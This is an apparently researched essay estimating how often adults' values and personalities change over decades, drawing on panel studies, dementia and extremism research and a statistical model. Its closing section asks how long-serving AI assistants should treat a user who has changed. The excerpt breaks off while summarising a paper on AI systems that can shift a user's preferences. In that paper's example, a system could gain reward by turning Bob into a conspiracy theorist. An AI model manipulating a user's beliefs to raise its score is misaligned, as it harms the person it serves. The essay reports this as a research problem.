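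Those low rates don't prove that prison changes anyone's mind, because the police watch released terrorists closely, which deters them and makes it hard to rejoin old networks. Even a 2% chance of returning to terrorism is more than 500 times the average American's chance of facing an extremist charge in 30 years. Europol notes that several of the people convicted in 2025 had earlier convictions for terrorism or other crimes, and that a man who carried out an attack in Germany that year had joined the Islamic State in Syria at least ten years before.

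Evidence from autobiographies suggests that people who leave terrorism often return to it. In *Returning to the Fight* (2021), Altier, Boyle and Horgan studied 87 autobiographies by people who had belonged to terrorist groups and found relatively high rates of return. The rates may be high partly because the study counted people who rejoined a group as well as those who committed new crimes, and because people with long, eventful careers are the most likely to write a memoir. Return became less likely with age, but marriage and children made no clear difference.

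Results from the Davis panel were similar for ordinary people. Its researchers expected events that former extremists often mention, such as a new job or a new child, to reduce support for violence. Of 18 events, only an improvement in people's finances reduced support across the whole panel, and only slightly. Among people who already thought violence was justified, no single event was linked to a change in either direction. The clearest exception was among people who had strongly approved of violent left-wing groups in 2022. Those who said their political beliefs had since changed a lot also became much less supportive of violence. That is close to saying that people leave when they stop believing, but it suggests that a helper should give more weight to a stated change of mind than to a wedding or a promotion.

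### What remains of the old identity

Former extremists may keep reactions they no longer want. For *Addicted to Hate*, Simi, Blee and colleagues (2017) interviewed 89 former American white supremacists at length about their life histories. Many said they still had unwanted racist thoughts, feelings and even bodily responses, often triggered by something in their surroundings. Some compared the experience to recovering from an addiction. The researchers call these lingering reactions "identity residual".

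The interviews can't show how common lingering hatred is among former white supremacists, because there is no list of them from which to draw a fair sample. Some interviewees may also have found addiction a comfortable way to explain things they were ashamed of. But the finding resembles the "religion residue" in people who have left a faith, and hatred practiced for years is unlikely to vanish the day someone renounces it. A helper would be wrong to conclude that someone had returned to extremism because they used an old slur in anger.

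R. Derek Black's departure from white nationalism is among the best-documented cases of leaving extremism, described in the journalist Eli Saslow's *Rising Out of Hatred* (2018) and Black's memoir, *The Klansman's Son* (2024). Black was born in 1989 to a former Ku Klux Klan leader who founded Stormfront, for years the largest white nationalist website. Black ran the site's children's page as a child and later hosted a radio show for the movement with their father. In 2010 Black enrolled at New College of Florida, a small liberal college, and said nothing about this past until another student exposed it the next year. Many students then shunned Black, but Matthew Stevenson, an observant Jewish student, invited Black to his weekly Sabbath dinners. Over about two years, Black kept attending the dinners and debated the supposed evidence for white nationalism with friends, one of whom rebutted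 it claim by claim. In 2013, at 24, Black publicly renounced the movement in a letter to the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremist groups, and has since spoken and written against it.

Black grew up inside the movement rather than turning to it, so a count of people who turn to extremism would miss a change of conviction as large as Black's. The case also tests whether we apply a threshold evenly. If Black at 19 had told a helper to keep paying for Stormfront whatever happened, hardly anyone would want the helper to keep paying after 2013. Yet many of the same people might want the woman's helper to keep protecting the forests after she joined her strict community. Both changes reverse a central commitment, and as in Tobia's experiments on Phineas Gage, we may react differently partly because we think one person changed for the better and the other for the worse.

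## Adjusting the estimate for a particular person

The rates so far describe an average adult, but a helper usually knows more about the person they are helping. They should adjust the estimate for youth, illness and a few drastic moves, such as emigrating, but hardly at all for most events that people expect to change them, including marriage and parenthood.

### Age

People in their early twenties change about twice as fast as people approaching 40, according to a rough calculation from the Dutch panel on values. If we again use the one-year correlation of .54 to correct for error, the 12-year correlation is .63 for the Millennials, whose average age at the start was 21, and .80 for Generation X, whose average age was 37. Since .80 × .80 is .64, the Millennials changed about as much in 12 years as Generation X would in 24. The baby boomers, who started at an average age of 54, changed more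 slowly still, at about two-thirds of the panel's average pace.

The multiplier of two is imprecise because the panel had so few Millennials. For personality traits, the older meta-analysis by Roberts and DelVecchio implies a multiplier of about 1.5 for college students compared with 30-year-olds. The multiplier is higher for religion, which Americans change at least three times as often per year between their late teens and 30 as they do afterward.

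The multiplier matters most over short periods, because it applies only while a person is young. A 24-year-old who changes at double speed until 30 and at the ordinary speed until 54 goes through 36 years' worth of ordinary change in 30 years. That raises the chance of moving more than one standard deviation on a given value from 28%, the middle estimate for adults in general, to only 31%. A helper planning for the next five years should apply the full multiplier.

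### Life events

Haehner, Krämer and colleagues (2025), in *Life events and personality trait change*, ran the largest test of whether life events change personality. They combined seven panels from four countries, totaling 196,256 people, and studied ten events. They compared each person's scores around the time of an event with that person's scores at other times, and adjusted for normal changes with age. Comparing people with themselves removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as the tendency of conscientious people to find work more easily.

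The effects were tiny, averaging 0.05 standard deviations among the trait changes that passed the statistical test. *Life Events and Personality Change* (Bühler, Orth and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 44 studies, had found somewhat larger effects. The table lists the main Big Five changes from both papers, in standard deviations. The changes came after the event unless marked otherwise.

| Event | Bühler and colleagues | Haehner and colleagues |
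|---|---|---|
| New relationship | Conscientiousness +0.15 | Extraversion +0.04 in the year before |
| First job (any new job in the seven panels) | Conscientiousness +0.28 | Conscientiousness +0.05, emotional stability +0.03 |
| Marriage | Openness −0.18 | Openness −0.05, conscientiousness +0.06 two years before |
| Birth of a child | Extraversion −0.10 | Openness −0.09 |
| Divorce | Conscientiousness +0.10 | Agreeableness +0.08, conscientiousness −0.09 in the year before |
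| Death of a spouse | No reliable change | Extraversion −0.08, emotional stability −0.11 in the year before |
| Retirement | No reliable change | No reliable change |

The two sets of results agree that marriage slightly lowers openness and that starting work slightly raises conscientiousness, but on little else. Haehner and colleagues turned the meta-analysis's findings into predictions, which overall did no better than chance. Two-thirds of the studies in the meta-analysis had no comparison group, so the changes they found after a first job may be ones that most 22-year-olds go through anyway. The 0.28 figure for first jobs also comes from only 612 people.

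A shift of 0.05 standard deviations hardly affects the chance of a large change. If trait stability is .98 a year, about 29% of people move more than one standard deviation on a given trait in 30 years. Adding a shift of 0.05 leaves that figure at 29%, and adding ten such shifts in the same direction would raise it to 36%.

These are averages, and people can react to the same event in opposite ways. One widow may withdraw from her friends, while another, whose marriage was unhappy, becomes more outgoing. *Individual Differences in Event-Related Personality Changes*, which reviewed 23 studies of 82,374 people, reports that researchers have yet to find a set of characteristics that reliably predicts how a person will react.

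Even traumatic events have no consistent effect on traits, according to the review by Bleidorn and colleagues. They found the most consistent effects for a first romantic relationship and for the move from school to college or work. Both usually happen to young people, so a helper who has already raised the estimate because the principal is young shouldn't raise it again for a first job.

Bereavement can easily look like a change of character. In the seven panels, people's satisfaction with life was 0.47 standard deviations lower in the year after a spouse's death, a far larger drop than any change in their traits. More than two years after the death, the difference was no longer reliable. If a principal gives an uncharacteristic instruction in the first year of mourning, a helper has good reason to ask again later.

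Values may respond to events a little more than traits do. Bardi and colleagues asked 135 Australian adults which major events they had gone through in the two years between surveys. Each event carried points for how disruptive it usually is, from 20 for changing schools to 100 for the death of a spouse. People's total points correlated at .25 with how much their values had changed, explaining about 6% of the differences in value change. Age correlated with value change at only −.15.

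Eventful years reliably predicted a larger change only in tradition, which became more important to some people and less important to others. Bardi and colleagues suggest that a shock may lead some people toward God and others away. If so, after a run of upheavals, a helper should widen the estimate of how far someone like the woman might move in both directions.

A longer study, *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife*, followed adults with an average age of 45 for nine years and found no link between life events and changes in their values. But its questionnaire was probably too noisy to detect a link of the size the Australian study found. The correlations between people's scores over time were only .13 to .23, far below those in other studies of values.

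### A larger change: medical students

Long training for a demanding role might change people more than a single event does. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* followed 244 students in Geneva from the start of medical school, at an average age of 21, to the end of their sixth year. Their agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations, more than ten times the typical effect of a life event. Three-quarters of the rise came in the first three years, before most of their clinical training. Neuroticism fell by 0.29 and conscientiousness by 0.25.

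The average correlation between students' scores over the six years was .56, close to Roberts and DelVecchio's figure of .54 for college students in general over a similar period. The medical students therefore changed about as much relative to their classmates as other people their age did, and only their rise in agreeableness was unusual.

It is hard to know whether medical school caused that rise, because the study covered one school and had no comparison group of young people doing something else, and agreeableness tends to rise at that age anyway. The students also rated themselves. Future doctors learn that they are supposed to be patient and compassionate, and they may have begun to describe themselves that way before they behaved any differently. Their ratings of their own conscientiousness fell, although the trait usually rises in the twenties, possibly because they were comparing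 themselves with unusually hard-working classmates. Ratings by friends from outside the school would have helped to show whether either trait had really changed.

### Choosing a setting or being changed by it

People who enter a new setting often have the values that suit it before they arrive. In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues studied three groups to see whether people's values already fitted the new setting at the start, which would suggest self-selection, and whether the fit improved with time, which would suggest socialization.

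The first group was 39 trainee police officers in England. In their second week, after only classroom work, they already valued conformity and power more, and self-direction less, than other Britons of similar age. Nine months later they had made arrests and worked alongside experienced officers, but their average values had not reliably changed.

The second group was 131 psychology students and 65 business students. From the start, the psychology students cared more about benevolence and universalism and less about power. School pupils who planned to study the two subjects differed in the same way 8 to 11 months before their courses began, so the universities can't have caused the difference. Over the next two years, neither set of students moved further toward the values of its future profession. Psychology students who were considering a career in management by their final year had come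 to care more about power, which hints at socialization. But they may have changed their career plans because their values had already changed.

Only the third group, 151 Poles who had moved to Britain within the previous three months, showed clear socialization. They answered three surveys over 18 months. They too had partly selected themselves, since on arrival they valued self-direction and stimulation more than people in Poland did, and tradition, conformity, security and power less. But over the 18 months their values became more like those of the British, and the overall difference shrank by about half.

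Self-direction and power each rose modestly, by about 0.3 standard deviations, and no other value changed reliably. Self-direction was already close to the British average when the migrants arrived and later rose above it, which looks more like a response to new freedom than like adopting local values. The analysis left out 40 people who had gone back to Poland, and they may have adapted least.

Bardi and colleagues suggest that values change when most of a person's life changes at once. A police officer who values independence can still pursue it at weekends, but a migrant has a new home, job, language and circle of friends. The study can't establish this, because it compared only three groups, which also differed in many other ways. If the suggestion is right, joining a strict religious community should affect values about as much as emigrating, because the community may also replace a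 member's home, work and friends.

The woman in the example probably didn't join her community at random. Before joining, she may already have come to care more about tradition and less about independence, and the community may then have strengthened that change. A helper should therefore treat a principal's decision to enter an all-encompassing setting as evidence that a change has already begun, and as a reason to expect more of it.

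### Deliberate change

People can also change their personalities on purpose, usually with help. *A Systematic Review of Personality Trait Change Through Intervention* (Roberts et al., 2017) combined 207 studies of psychotherapy, medication and other treatments that had measured traits. Over an average of 24 weeks, traits changed by 0.37 standard deviations in the desired direction. Emotional stability changed most, by 0.57, while extraversion changed by 0.23. The changes persisted in studies that retested people after treatment ended.

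Some of this improvement would have happened without treatment. People tend to seek therapy when they feel worst, and their scores return to normal as their mood improves. But therapy also helps people who have been anxious since childhood, and for them a lasting fall in neuroticism is a real change.

Mirjam Stieger and colleagues (2021) tested whether people who were not patients could also change. In *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*, 1,523 adults chose a trait they wanted to raise or lower and used a smartphone coaching app for three months. The app set small tasks, reminded people of their goals and asked them to reflect on their progress. Those who wanted to raise a trait reported an increase of 0.52 standard deviations, and those who wanted to lower one reported a decrease of 0.58.

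Friends, relatives and partners also noticed the increases, which they put at 0.35. They reported a decrease of only 0.22, which was not statistically reliable. Most people who wanted a decrease wanted to be less neurotic, and worry is hard for others to see. In both kinds of report, the changes lasted at least three months after the coaching ended. However, the comparison group waited only one month before starting the app, so the trial cannot show how participants would have changed over the full six months without it.

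Haehner, Wright and Bleidorn (2024) reviewed 30 long-term studies and concluded that wanting to change a trait does little by itself, but structured programs help. Weiss and colleagues (2024) studied 59 people with depression who received either psilocybin, a psychedelic drug, with psychological support or a standard antidepressant. Neuroticism fell in both groups and was still lower six months later, with no reliable difference between the treatments. This is a reason not to assume that a dramatic experience changes personality more than a standard antidepressant does.

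Trials seldom follow people for more than a year, so nobody knows how much of a deliberate change lasts for 30 years. If a shift of 0.5 standard deviations did last, it would raise the chance of moving more than one standard deviation on that trait from 29% to 36%. A helper would rarely need to worry about a deliberate change, because the younger self wanted it.

### Illness and injury

Dementia changes personality far more than any life event or treatment. In a 2011 review of studies of Alzheimer's disease, Robins Wahlin and Byrne found that relatives typically described conscientiousness as having fallen by two to three standard deviations from before the illness. Extraversion fell and neuroticism rose by one to two standard deviations each, while agreeableness and openness fell by less. These changes appeared early in the disease.

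Those figures are probably too high. In most of the studies, relatives rated the patient's earlier personality from memory, and someone caring for an ill husband may remember him as more capable and cheerful than he was. Some of the questions also measure symptoms, so a person who can no longer remember appointments will score low on being organized, whatever their character. But even if the true changes were half as large, a typical patient's conscientiousness would still change by more than one standard deviation.

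Frontotemporal dementia can reverse a person's social character. Rankin and colleagues (2003) asked relatives to describe patients before and after the illness began. Warm people had become cold when the disease mainly affected the temporal lobes, and assertive people had become submissive when it mainly affected the frontal lobes.

The disease can affect convictions too. In *Neuroanatomy of the self* (2001), Bruce Miller and colleagues reported that 7 of 72 patients with frontotemporal dementia had dramatically changed their political, social or religious values. In six of the seven, the damage was greatest in the frontal lobe on the side of the brain that doesn't control language, usually the right. The patients came from a specialist clinic, which probably attracts unusual cases. The disease is also rare, with a lifetime risk of about one in 740 for the whole family of related disorders.

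Brain injuries can have similar effects. Brooks and colleagues (1986) followed people who had survived severe head injuries and asked their relatives whether the patient's personality had changed. After one year 60% said it had, and after five years 74% did. But the question is vague, and a relative may say yes because the patient is tired, irritable or slow. More careful measurement gives lower figures. Norup and Mortensen (2015) had relatives of 22 people with severe brain injuries fill in a Big Five questionnaire twice, once to describe the person before the injury and once to describe them after it. By the Reliable Change Index, 13 of the 22 had changed on at least one of the five traits, but measurement error alone would make about five people appear to have changed.

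Severe brain injuries are too uncommon to add much to the rate for a whole population, but dementia is very common. In *Lifetime risk and projected burden of dementia*, Michael Fang and colleagues (2025) followed about 15,000 Americans and estimated that 42% of people who reach 55 will develop dementia by 95. Most of the risk comes late, with about 4% developing it by 75 and 20% by 85.

This is why illness may be the largest source of drastic change late in life. If half of the people who develop dementia change drastically, 10% of 55-year-olds will have done so by 85. The one-half figure is a guess. Relatives' ratings suggest a higher share, but some people develop dementia so late that they die while it is still mild. By comparison, an estimated 1% to 5% of adults have a conversion or loss of faith that reverses a central commitment between ages 30 and 60, and well under 1% become extremists.

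The answer also depends on the threshold, because dementia often takes away traits such as conscientiousness and compassion but less often turns people against what they believed in. If one in ten patients with any kind of dementia reversed their values, as in Miller's clinic, 2% of 55-year-olds would do so by age 85, about the same as for religion. The true figure is probably lower, since most patients have Alzheimer's disease, which usually does less damage to the frontal lobes in its early years.

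The long-term panels would mostly miss these changes, because people with dementia tend to drop out and those who remain may not know that they have changed. Rankin and colleagues (2005) found that patients' descriptions of themselves matched their relatives' descriptions of the patients before the illness. Asking a principal whether they feel like the same person is therefore least useful when they have changed the most.

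### Two people

Marek is 24 and has just moved from Poland to Britain for his first job. Ruth is 58, has lived in the same town for decades and lost her husband last year. The table shows three estimates adjusted for each of them.

| Chance over the next 30 years | Adults in general | Marek, 24 | Ruth, 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving more than one standard deviation on self-direction | 28% | 33% | 21% |
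| Reversing a central commitment by changing or losing religion | 1–5% | 2–7% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Changing drastically through dementia or brain injury | – | Under 1% | 13% |

Marek's youth raises the first figure from 28% to 31%, and the shift of 0.3 standard deviations found in Polish migrants raises it to 33%. His new job adds nothing, because its effect is too small and the allowance for his age already covers most of it. For religion, he has six years left in the period when people switch most, so his estimate includes half of the 3% to 5% for the late teens to 30, plus four-fifths of the 1% to 5% for the following 30 years. Both ranges come from American surveys, and his own chance depends on how religious he is now. If self-direction is already one of his most important values, 33% is probably too high, because people's most important values change least.

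Dutch baby boomers changed more slowly, which lowers Ruth's first figure to 21%. We can halve her estimate for religion, because New Zealanders in their fifties left their religion about half as often as those in their thirties. Her husband's death changes neither figure, although a helper should expect her to be unhappy for a year or two. Her chance of developing dementia by 88 is a little over 25%, and half of that is 13%.

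Ruth is therefore less likely than Marek to change her mind but more likely to change drastically. Almost all of her risk of drastic change comes after 75, so a helper could reasonably treat her as more settled than Marek for the next 15 years. A genetic test could change the estimate more than any event in her life so far. If she carried two copies of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, her chance of developing dementia by 95 would be nearly 60%.

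## Calculating how often adults change greatly

No long-term study seems to have counted how many adults make a large change in their basic values. The closest evidence comes from studies that correlate each person's ranking of values at one time with their ranking years later. In the Dutch panel, Leijen and colleagues found that this correlation was below .47 for a quarter of people over 12 years. Vecchione and colleagues followed young Italians over two periods of four years. A quarter of them had correlations of about .45 or lower in the first period, and a quarter had correlations of about .61 or lower in the second.

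Neither study sets a cutoff for a large change, and rankings can make a small change look large. Someone who cares almost equally about three values can reverse their ranking without caring noticeably more or less about any of them.

Researchers have directly counted how many people's personality traits change. In *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?*, neuroticism reliably fell in 18.8% of students and reliably rose in 7.0% between their first and sixth years of study, about five years apart. But a reliable change can still be modest. To estimate how often adults' values change greatly, we need a model.

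### A map of values

We can plot a person's values as a point on Schwartz's two axes, one between openness to change and conservation and the other between self-enhancement and self-transcendence. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average. If the woman in the example was one standard deviation toward openness at 30 and one toward conservation at 60, and didn't move on the other axis, she moved two standard deviations. Someone who moved 1.4 on each axis would have moved about the same distance.

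The model assumes that scores on both axes follow a bell curve, that the axes are unrelated, and that neither the average nor the spread of scores changes. The chance of moving farther than some distance t then takes four steps to work out:

1. On each axis, people's changes have a variance of 2(1 − ρ), where ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between the two times after correction for measurement error.
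2. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance a person moves is the sum of the squared changes on the two axes, so its average is 4(1 − ρ).
3. The height of a bell curve depends on the square of the change. Multiplying the curves for the two axes adds their squares, so the chance of any particular move depends only on its length, whatever its direction.
4. Adding up the chances of all moves longer than t gives the formula:

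chance of moving more than t = exp(−t² / (4(1 − ρ))).

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If ρ is .7 and t is 2, the chance is exp(−4/1.2), or 3.6%. The table gives other results, and its last column sets ρ to zero to show how often two strangers would be that far apart.

| Distance moved | ρ = .8 | ρ = .7 | ρ = .6 | Two strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1.5 standard deviations | 6% | 15% | 25% | 57% |
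| More than 2 standard deviations | 0.7% | 3.6% | 8.2% | 37% |
| More than 3 standard deviations | 0.001% | 0.06% | 0.4% | 11% |

A person who has moved two standard deviations differs more from their former self, in these values, than most pairs of strangers differ from each other. A person who has moved 1.5 standard deviations differs slightly less from their former self than a typical pair of strangers differ from each other.

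The choice of threshold matters as much as the data. When ρ is .7, lowering the threshold from 2 to 1.5 raises the share of people counted as changing greatly from 3.6% to 15%. With the threshold kept at 2, ρ would have to fall to .47 to produce the same increase.

The chance also depends on where a person starts. If individuals move but the spread of scores stays the same, people near the edge of the map must move toward the middle on average. With ρ at .7, the chance of moving more than two standard deviations is about 2% for someone who starts at the center and about 5% for someone who starts two standard deviations from it.

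*Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* found some evidence of this drift. It measured the four broad groups of values twice and corrected for error. People who started high on a group tended to fall, with correlations between starting score and change of −.21 to −.40, although only two of the four were statistically reliable. The model predicts −.39 when ρ is .7. None of the four averages changed reliably, though individuals differed in how they changed.

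### Crossing the average

A looser test asks whether someone has crossed the population average on one axis, for example by going from more open than most people to more conservative than most. Under the same assumptions, the chance is

arccos(ρ) / π,

where arccos(ρ) is the angle, in radians, whose cosine is ρ. For strangers the chance is 50%, as we would expect. If ρ is .7, it is about 25%, seven times the chance of moving two standard deviations on the map.

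Many of the people who cross the average hardly move. About a fifth of them change by less than half a standard deviation on that axis, and nearly three-fifths change by less than one. Someone who starts 0.1 standard deviations above the average has a 46% chance of ending up below it, while someone who starts two standard deviations above has only a 2.5% chance. Crossing is easy to describe ("she used to be on the open side and now she isn't"), but it would count many people as greatly changed when their friends had noticed nothing.

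### Choosing the stability

We next choose ρ for 10, 20 and 40 years. In the Dutch panel, the correlation over 12 years was .64 or .82, depending on how we correct for error. The lines Leijen and colleagues fitted to each person's seven scores support the higher figure, because they imply correlations from .78 for power to .87 for conformity, with an average of .83.

An older study used a different list of values. In the 1930s, the psychologist Kelly gave engaged couples a questionnaire about six kinds of value (theoretical, economic, aesthetic, social, political and religious), and they answered it again 20 years later. Replication Index compares these results with correlations over one year. For religious values, the correlation was .75 after one year and .60 after 20. Measurement error lowers both figures by the same proportion, so dividing .60 by .75 removes its effect and gives a stability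 of .80 over 19 years, or .988 a year. Social values were the least stable, at .961 a year, and the average for the six was .98. The couples were a selective group who lived through the Second World War between the two surveys, so their values may have changed more or less than other people's.

The same method gives a similar answer for the German general-population panel, which measured all four of Schwartz's broad groups of values. From the figures Smallenbroek and colleagues report, the average correlation was .54 between 1992 and 1995 and .45 between 1995 and 2004, which implies a stability of about .97 a year. The participants' average age rose from 23 to 35 over the period, and values change faster at those ages than they do later, so .98 is a reasonable middle estimate for adults in general.

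The table applies the formula to three assumptions about stability. The figures in parentheses are the shares of people who would move more than 1.5 and more than 2 standard deviations on the map.

| Assumption | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change levels off after 12 years, at .82 | .85 (2%, 0.1%) | .82 (4%, 0.4%) | .82 (4%, 0.4%) |
| Stability is .98 every year | .82 (4%, 0.4%) | .67 (18%, 5%) | .45 (36%, 16%) |
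| Stability is .64 every 12 years | .69 (16%, 4%) | .48 (34%, 15%) | .23 (48%, 27%) |

The first row probably overstates stability. Replication Index reports that a model in which traits stop changing within about ten years doesn't fit American data, because correlations were lower over 20 years than over ten. The meta-analysis *Individual Differences in Personality Trait Changes Across the Lifespan* likewise found that differences in how people change grow with time. But both results cover only traits, and neither rules out a later plateau.

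The middle row also shows why a single yearly rate would mislead. By the formula, 11% of people would be more than two standard deviations from their starting point after 30 years, which averages to about one person in 270 per year. But only about one in 260 would be that far away after the first 10 years, because gradual changes take time to add up. A helper hired last year therefore has much less reason to expect a large change than one hired 25 years ago.

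### Adding sudden changes

Religious conversion or loss of faith, radicalization and illness are harder to add, because the panels already include some of the people affected. If a panel member converts and keeps answering the surveys, the change lowers the correlation, but the bell curve treats it as slightly more change in everyone instead of a large change in one person. Simply adding converts to the model's result would count part of their change twice.

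We can avoid this by taking the sudden changes out of the average before counting them separately. Suppose that between ages 30 and 60, 3% of adults reverse a central commitment through religion, 0.2% become extremists and 0.5% change drastically through illness or injury. Suppose also that each of these people moves three standard deviations on the map. That is a generous assumption, because only about one pair of strangers in nine is so far apart, and some converts keep most of their old values, as Dorothy Day did. For the middle estimate of stability, the calculation is:

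1. The average squared distance over 30 years is 4 × (1 − .545) = 1.82.
2. The 3.7% who change suddenly contribute 0.037 × 3² = 0.33 of that.
3. The other 96.3% have an average squared distance of (1.82 − 0.33) / 0.963 = 1.54.
4. Of those, exp(−4/1.54), or 7.5%, move more than two standard deviations, which is 7.2% of all adults.
5. Adding back the 3.7% gives 10.9%.

If everyone who changed suddenly stayed in the panels, counting those changes separately makes almost no difference to the 11.1% that the formula alone gave. If they all dropped out, the panels would cover only the remaining 96.3%, and the total would be 14.4%. If half dropped out, it would be about 13%.

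Sudden changes matter far more if values are otherwise very stable. When change levels off at .82, the formula predicts that only 0.4% of people move more than two standard deviations. Counting even 1.15% of people separately as sudden changers (1% from religion and 0.15% from extremism) raises the total to 1.3%, and most of those people would be converts.

### Where the model could be wrong

Conversions are one example of how the bell curve may have too few people in its tails. Suppose that nine people in ten have a stability of .9 and the tenth has a stability of .1. The average is still .82, but 3.3% of people would move more than two standard deviations instead of 0.4%. Such a mixture makes little difference when change is already common. If four-fifths of people had a stability of .65 and the rest about .13, the average would match the middle estimate for 30 years and the share moving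 that far would stay at 11%.

The long tail of very low correlations in the Dutch rankings may be evidence for such a mixture, but some of that tail could be due to chance because there were only nine values to rank.

Dropout probably makes the estimates too low. Of the 7,453 Australians who answered Lake and colleagues' survey of values, 2,875 answered again two years later. Those who left were younger, which is a reason to expect more change, and cared more about stimulation, pleasure, achievement and power. If the 24% of Dutch panel members who completed every survey had a stability of .7 and everyone else had one of .6, the true share moving more than two standard deviations would be 7%, twice the 3.6% estimated from those who completed every survey.

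Correlation between the axes has a smaller effect. Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018), in *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, studied how closely the four broad groups of values are related in different countries. Rudnev's *Relations between values vary with economic development*, which describes data from about half a million people, reports that openness to change tends to go with self-enhancement, and conservation with self-transcendence. In most countries, the contrast between concern for oneself and concern for society accounts for most of the pattern. The contrast between growth and self-protection is pronounced only in richer countries.

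Large moves are more common if people's changes on the two axes are correlated, because more of the movement then happens in one direction. With ρ at .7 and a correlation of .5 between the changes, the share of people who move more than two standard deviations rises from 3.6% to 4.5%, and the share who move more than 1.5 stays at 15%. Even if the changes were perfectly correlated, these shares would rise only to 7% and 17%.

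The model holds averages constant, but they also change. At the yearly rates that Smallenbroek and Stanciu estimate, the importance of stimulation and achievement would each fall by 0.45 standard deviations over 30 years. If the whole population shifted by half a standard deviation on the map, the middle estimate would rise from 11% to 14%. Most of that extra change would be in the direction people usually change as they age, and a principal's younger self might well have expected it.

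In *The structure of intraindividual value change*, the two axes also captured only about a third of the variation in how people changed. A person who switched from one religion to another, or from one cause to its rival, might not move on either axis. People's most important values are the most stable, so a single ρ probably overstates the chance that a principal will abandon the values they care about most.

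### Low, middle and high estimates

The table gives estimates for someone aged 30 over the next 30 years. The first two rows come from the correlations alone. The next two also include sudden changes, assuming that all the people who changed suddenly stayed in the panels (low estimate), half of them did (middle estimate) or none did (high estimate). The high estimate also uses the top of each earlier range: 5% for religion, 0.3% for extremism and 1% for illness.

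| Threshold | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the average between openness and conservation | 19% | 32% | 39% |
| Moving more than 1 standard deviation on that axis | 10% | 29% | 39% |
| Moving more than 1.5 standard deviations on the map | 4% | 29% | 47% |
| Moving more than 2 standard deviations on the map | 1% | 13% | 27% |
| Reversing a central commitment | 3% | 8% | 20% |

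For the first four thresholds, the estimates depend most on whether change levels off after about 12 years. This assumption accounts for most of the gap between the low and middle estimates, and long-term surveys of Schwartz's values could settle it within a couple of decades. The gap between the middle and high estimates comes mainly from how much of the low correlation in the Dutch panel we attribute to measurement error. At two standard deviations, the low estimate also depends heavily on the shape of the curve, since a small group of very changeable people could triple that estimate.

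The last row combines the 1% to 5% who reverse a central commitment through religion with the 2% to 15% who reverse a central moral or political conviction, rather than using the map. The high estimate also adds a little for extremism. The middle figure is based on assumed rates of 3% for religion and 5% for other convictions, and the 5% is a judgment. The result depends most on how many lasting changes of opinion are real reversals, which no survey has measured. The estimate also covers only one moral or political conviction per person, though someone who cares deeply about several causes has more chances to turn against one.

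The table has no row for the loss of moral traits such as honesty or compassion, because the long-term studies don't count how often it happens. Illness is the best-documented cause, but it matters mostly after 60. A 55-year-old's 10% chance of drastic change from dementia by age 85 may be as large as their chance of a large change through gradual drift.

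## What the rates mean for AI assistants that serve someone for decades

No AI assistant has yet served anyone for decades. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and introduced its memory feature in February 2024 (*Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*). According to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025), Claude began carrying context across "weeks and months" for individual subscribers only in October 2025. How an assistant should treat a user who has changed over 30 years is therefore still a design question.

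### What assistants remember now

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on a user's past chats, saved memories, standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. It doesn't retain every detail, but OpenAI sets no separate limit on how much chat history it can refer to. The newest version continually updates a summary of the user. Gangwar (2026) reports in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that it also revises old memories as time passes to keep them relevant.

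Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a similar system, which saves entries by topic during a chat. An entry remains even if the user deletes the chat it came from. Users can also import memories from other companies' assistants, so a record could outlast the product that created it. By default, Claude doesn't store information about religious beliefs, politics or health, but users can change this.

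Companies keep the records for different lengths of time. Google deletes activity in its Gemini apps after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 or 36 months or turns deletion off. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives no fixed period, only "as long as reasonably necessary".

These designs mostly favor the present self. If the woman in the example told ChatGPT at 30 to protect her gifts to the forests, and later talked mainly about her congregation, an updated summary might drop the forests, though the original chat would still be in her history unless she had deleted it. With Claude's default settings, the memory would leave out her conversion, the change that matters most. The record may also be wrong. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* cites OpenAI's own figures, which show the long-term accuracy of ChatGPT's memory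 rising from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026.

### Present wishes, earlier wishes or both

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with a small version of the woman's case. Alice has health problems, so she asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food.

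The assistant could follow her present wishes and order the food. That respects her freedom to change her mind, but it makes her first request pointless, since she made it for exactly this moment. Or it could hold to her first request and refuse. Refusing may be what she needs a week later, but it is harder to defend ten years later, when she may have recovered or decided she would rather enjoy her meals.

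A third option is to weigh both. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that people whose values change should be guided by a weighted sum of their past, present and expected future values. But the weights are hard to choose. Suppose the woman would rate continuing the gifts at +10 when she is 30 and at −10 when she is 60. Equal weights give zero, and unequal weights favor whichever self has more weight, so whoever sets the weights in effect decides the case.

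### When the assistant can change what people want

An assistant also affects what its user comes to want, which complicates all three options. Engineers usually describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function scores the result. The system learns to maximize the total score. In Carroll and colleagues' version, the reward function depends on the person's "cognitive state", written θ (theta), which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world, so the same action can score well under one θ and badly under another.

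Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can show him some, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as he was or returns him to that state. The scores are:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

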